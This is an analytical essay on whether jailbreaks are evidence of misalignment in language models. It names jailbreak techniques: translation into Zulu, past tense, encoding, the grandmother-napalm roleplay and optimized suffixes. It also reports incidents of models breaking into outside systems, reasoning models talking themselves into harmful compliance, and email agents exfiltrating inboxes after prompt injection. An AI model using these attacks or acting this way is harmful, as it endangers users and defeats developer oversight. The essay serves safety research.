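Jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety training, have also come up in a wider dispute about whether people will be able to control advanced AI. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that jailbreaks are not evidence that AI systems are hard to control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method".

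Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, quoted that passage in a comment on a critique by Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Marks wrote that he didn't really understand the point. He argued that if a developer wants a model never to write racist text, whatever the input, and a little adversarial pressure makes it do so, then the developer has failed to align the model, although he accepted that the attacker has succeeded in aligning it. He suspected that this happens partly because of drives left over from pretraining, such as a drive to continue a text as ordinary web pages would.

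Another commenter replied that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, so the examples show people keeping control of the model.

The two sides largely agree on what happens in a jailbreak but differ over whose control matters. Belrose and Pope count any successful steering by a person as control, while Marks counts steering against the developer's wishes as a failure. The case for discounting flipped refusals also treats a jailbreak as steering, but it doesn't lead to Belrose and Pope's optimism, because a model that obeys whoever finds the right string may be dangerous even if its own tendencies are harmless.

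Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, criticizes the essay on different grounds. He agrees that some people use jailbreaks to argue that AI is hard to control, but says the community concerned with existential risk does not make this argument. He worries instead about AI systems that are much more capable than people and pursue their own goals. A successful attack on a chatbot is poor evidence for or against that risk, since the attacker supplies the goal.

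The same disagreement appears briefly in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *stop posting prompt injections on twitter and calling it "misalignment"*. One participant suggests that a model that gives a user bomb instructions is aligned with the user but misaligned with the company that trained it to refuse. Another replies that the model isn't acting as an agent at all, and that someone is using it against its maker's wishes. The second participant compares this to making pornography with a deepfake generator, which they say nobody calls misalignment.

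### The case that jailbreaks reveal misalignment

A later post on the same forum, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, defends the opposite reading. Inner misalignment means that training gives a model a different objective from the one its developers intended. The post focuses on clearly harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. The rule against helping with them is simple, common in training data and heavily reinforced, and companies have strong incentives to make models follow it. Models appear to know that such requests are wrong even while they comply. The post concludes that models learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which produce the right refusals only on inputs like those in training.

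The post rejects the objection that jailbreaks are just a lack of robustness, because the models seem to know the rule and break it anyway. But almost all its examples are tricks a person could type: translating the request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense, encoding it or wrapping it in a programming task. A model that declines a request in English and accepts it in Zulu has failed to generalize a simple rule, and a deep value should have prevented that. An optimized suffix is different, because the search would have found a string that forces nearly any short output.

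One commenter on the post argued that alignment is a property of agents, and that a language model is better understood as a simulator of many characters. In this interpretation, a prompt that tells the model to play an assistant without rules replaces the usual character without changing that character's values. The post's author replied that what matters is whether the whole model is safe. On that view, making a model safe includes keeping the well-behaved character in control.

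The same commenter argued that many jailbreaks deceive a model without changing its morals. A well-known one asks the model to play the user's late grandmother, who used to recite the recipe for napalm at bedtime. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, and repeating it would do little harm. The model was wrong to believe the story, but its moral judgment may be sound. Another participant objected that gibberish can't work this way, because it doesn't give the model a false belief that would justify the answer. This seems right for most optimized suffixes, so anyone who wants to excuse a flipped refusal needs an explanation other than deception.

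### Dispositions and reachable behaviour

Two quantities get confused in these disputes. One is how often a model behaves harmfully on the inputs it ordinarily receives. The other is how likely harmful behaviour becomes on the worst input that anyone could give it:

D = average of P(harm | x) over ordinary inputs x

R = maximum of P(harm | x) over all allowed inputs x

D describes a disposition and R describes reachable behaviour, so R can be close to 1 while D is close to 0. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. Even if 10⁷⁰ of them flipped a particular refusal, a randomly drawn suffix would do so only about once in 10²⁰ attempts. A search can find one easily enough, but a user will practically never type one by accident.

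A flipped refusal shows that R is high for that request. It provides almost no evidence about D, which researchers have to estimate from behaviour on ordinary inputs. Marks describes a developer who wants a model never to write racist text, whatever it reads. This is a standard for R, and a single successful suffix is enough for a model to fail it. The argument about values mostly concerns D and how a model handles new situations that nobody designed to defeat it.

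This doesn't make R unimportant. Carlini and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs are worth studying because real attackers may use them and because they reveal a system's worst-case behaviour, which matters for something like a self-driving car even if nobody would attack it. They add that if an advanced model could threaten humanity, an attack that made it misaligned even once would be devastating.

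A high R may also be tolerable if the dangerous inputs are hard enough to find. One commenter on the misalignment post points out that every cryptographic system has adversarial inputs, such as the correct password, and that humans have them too. GCG showed that such inputs were easy to find for open models.

Which inputs count as ordinary rather than adversarial can also change. Once someone publishes a universal suffix, anyone can paste it into a prompt, and it becomes one of the model's ordinary inputs. D then rises even though the model hasn't changed.

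### Can a firmly held value yield to a string?

A critic may reply that if the right string can undo a value, the model never held it firmly. A person holds a value firmly if it survives temptation, argument and pressure. Each of these gives them a reason to act differently, and they consider that reason but keep to the value anyway.

Millière uses this ability to explain why people resist manipulation better than language models do. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive responses from slower deliberation, which lets people notice that two norms conflict and override their first impulse. Someone who has promised to meet a friend but comes across a serious accident can work out that helping matters more. Millière argues that safety training gives models only shallow behavioural dispositions, one towards helpfulness and another against harm, and that the prompt's framing determines which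 prevails. He adds that training models to reason at length hasn't solved the problem.

His main examples give the model a reason to comply. In one, a student asks for a one-sided defense of an offensive position to practice for a school debate. Helping and avoiding harm conflict here even if the student's story is true. A gibberish suffix contains no such reason, so it doesn't test whether a model can weigh reasons. A model that weighs them well might still comply when given the suffix.

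But the critic can reasonably reply that the harmful request is still in plain language beside the gibberish. A careful person who received a request for bomb instructions followed by a page of nonsense would decline, because the nonsense doesn't make the request less harmful.

The model's attention may explain the difference. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a suffix can crowd out the request in the model's attention just before the reply begins, so the model may make little use of the request when it would normally start to refuse. But the model goes on to answer the request, so the information does reach the rest of the reply. A deep value, as defined above, should have had further chances to affect the reply. Continued compliance over several paragraphs is therefore better evidence of a shallow value than the initial switch from refusing to complying.

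### The drugged person

People's behaviour under drugs or threats offers a useful comparison. Few would conclude that someone who revealed a friend's secret after being drugged had been disloyal all along, or that a bank clerk who handed over money at gunpoint approved of theft. In both cases, observers expect loyal and disloyal people to behave in much the same way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

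An optimized suffix is more like a drug than like coercion, because a drug changes what a person does without persuading them. Coercion works through the victim's reasons. A threatened bank clerk, for example, decides that staying alive matters more than the bank's money. A suffix contains no threat and offers nothing in exchange. Some models objected to an obscenity just after a suffix made them write it, a little like a person recovering as a drug wears off.

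However, drugs usually impair a person in many ways, while some suffixes have quite selective effects. The suffixes that made small models reason at greater length didn't reduce the models' accuracy on mathematics problems. A model that complies because of a suffix, when it would otherwise have refused, may write clear, competent instructions, and a person who did so would not seem drugged.

A drug also enters the body by a different route from speech. A language model receives the request and the suffix in the same prompt, so there is no clear point where ordinary influence ends and drugging begins. The suffix differs from ordinary text in how someone chose its tokens and how unusual they are.

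The most serious problem is that the comparison assumes the value exists. People excuse the drugged friend because they have years of other evidence of the friend's loyalty. For a model, similar evidence would come from its behaviour in varied, unforced situations and from studies of its internal workings. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the opening of a reply, which is evidence of this kind and suggests that the values are shallow. Without such evidence, the comparison shows only that a model could have a value and still yield to a suffix.

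Responsibility also differs between the two cases. A person usually can't prevent being drugged, and drugging one person doesn't affect anyone else. A universal suffix works on every copy of a model, and the developer can test for the weakness before release. So even if the model's values aren't to blame for the output, the developer shouldn't deploy the model without other protection.

### Failures the argument doesn't excuse

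Jailbreaks in plain language need separate treatment. Besides attacks that exploit conflicts between norms, Millière lists attacks that disguise a request, give examples of compliance or assign the model a role. A deep value should resist many of these. If such an attack succeeded with probability 0.8 against shallow values and 0.2 against deep ones, a success would favor shallow values by a likelihood ratio of 4. But a commenter on the misalignment post notes that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak often makes it much less effective, so some readable attacks may depend partly on their exact tokens, as suffixes do.

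Refusals can also be removed by changing a model's weights, but the altered model is no longer the one whose values are in question, so its answers aren't direct evidence about the original. The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes Heretic, a method that easily removes the guardrails from open models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the newspaper that this had been very complicated a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone. The ease of the change may be evidence about how deeply safety training had affected the original model.

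Models sometimes behave harmfully without an attacker. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that, after harmless training on mathematics or code, reasoning models can justify complying with harmful requests, for example by assuming that the user has good intentions. Nobody searched for an input to cause this, so general steerability can't explain it. General steerability also can't explain the incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests without any adversarial suffix.

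The argument also doesn't reduce the security problem. Geiping and colleagues note that if an application only returns text, the worst outcome is that a user gets information they shouldn't have or uses a travel assistant to do their homework. An assistant that handles email could do much more damage, because a malicious message could make it send a copy of the whole inbox to an attacker and then delete the evidence.

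Jiang and Haghtalab explain that physical systems may be even more exposed to these attacks than chatbots. An attacker who forces a chatbot to print an exact text learns nothing new, because they must already have the text. But someone who wants a drone to hit a building may well know the path it has to fly, and then needs only an input that produces that path.

Governments may also act on what a model can be made to do, whatever its values are. Willison quotes a statement from Anthropic saying that the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It believed the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had identified a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all already known.
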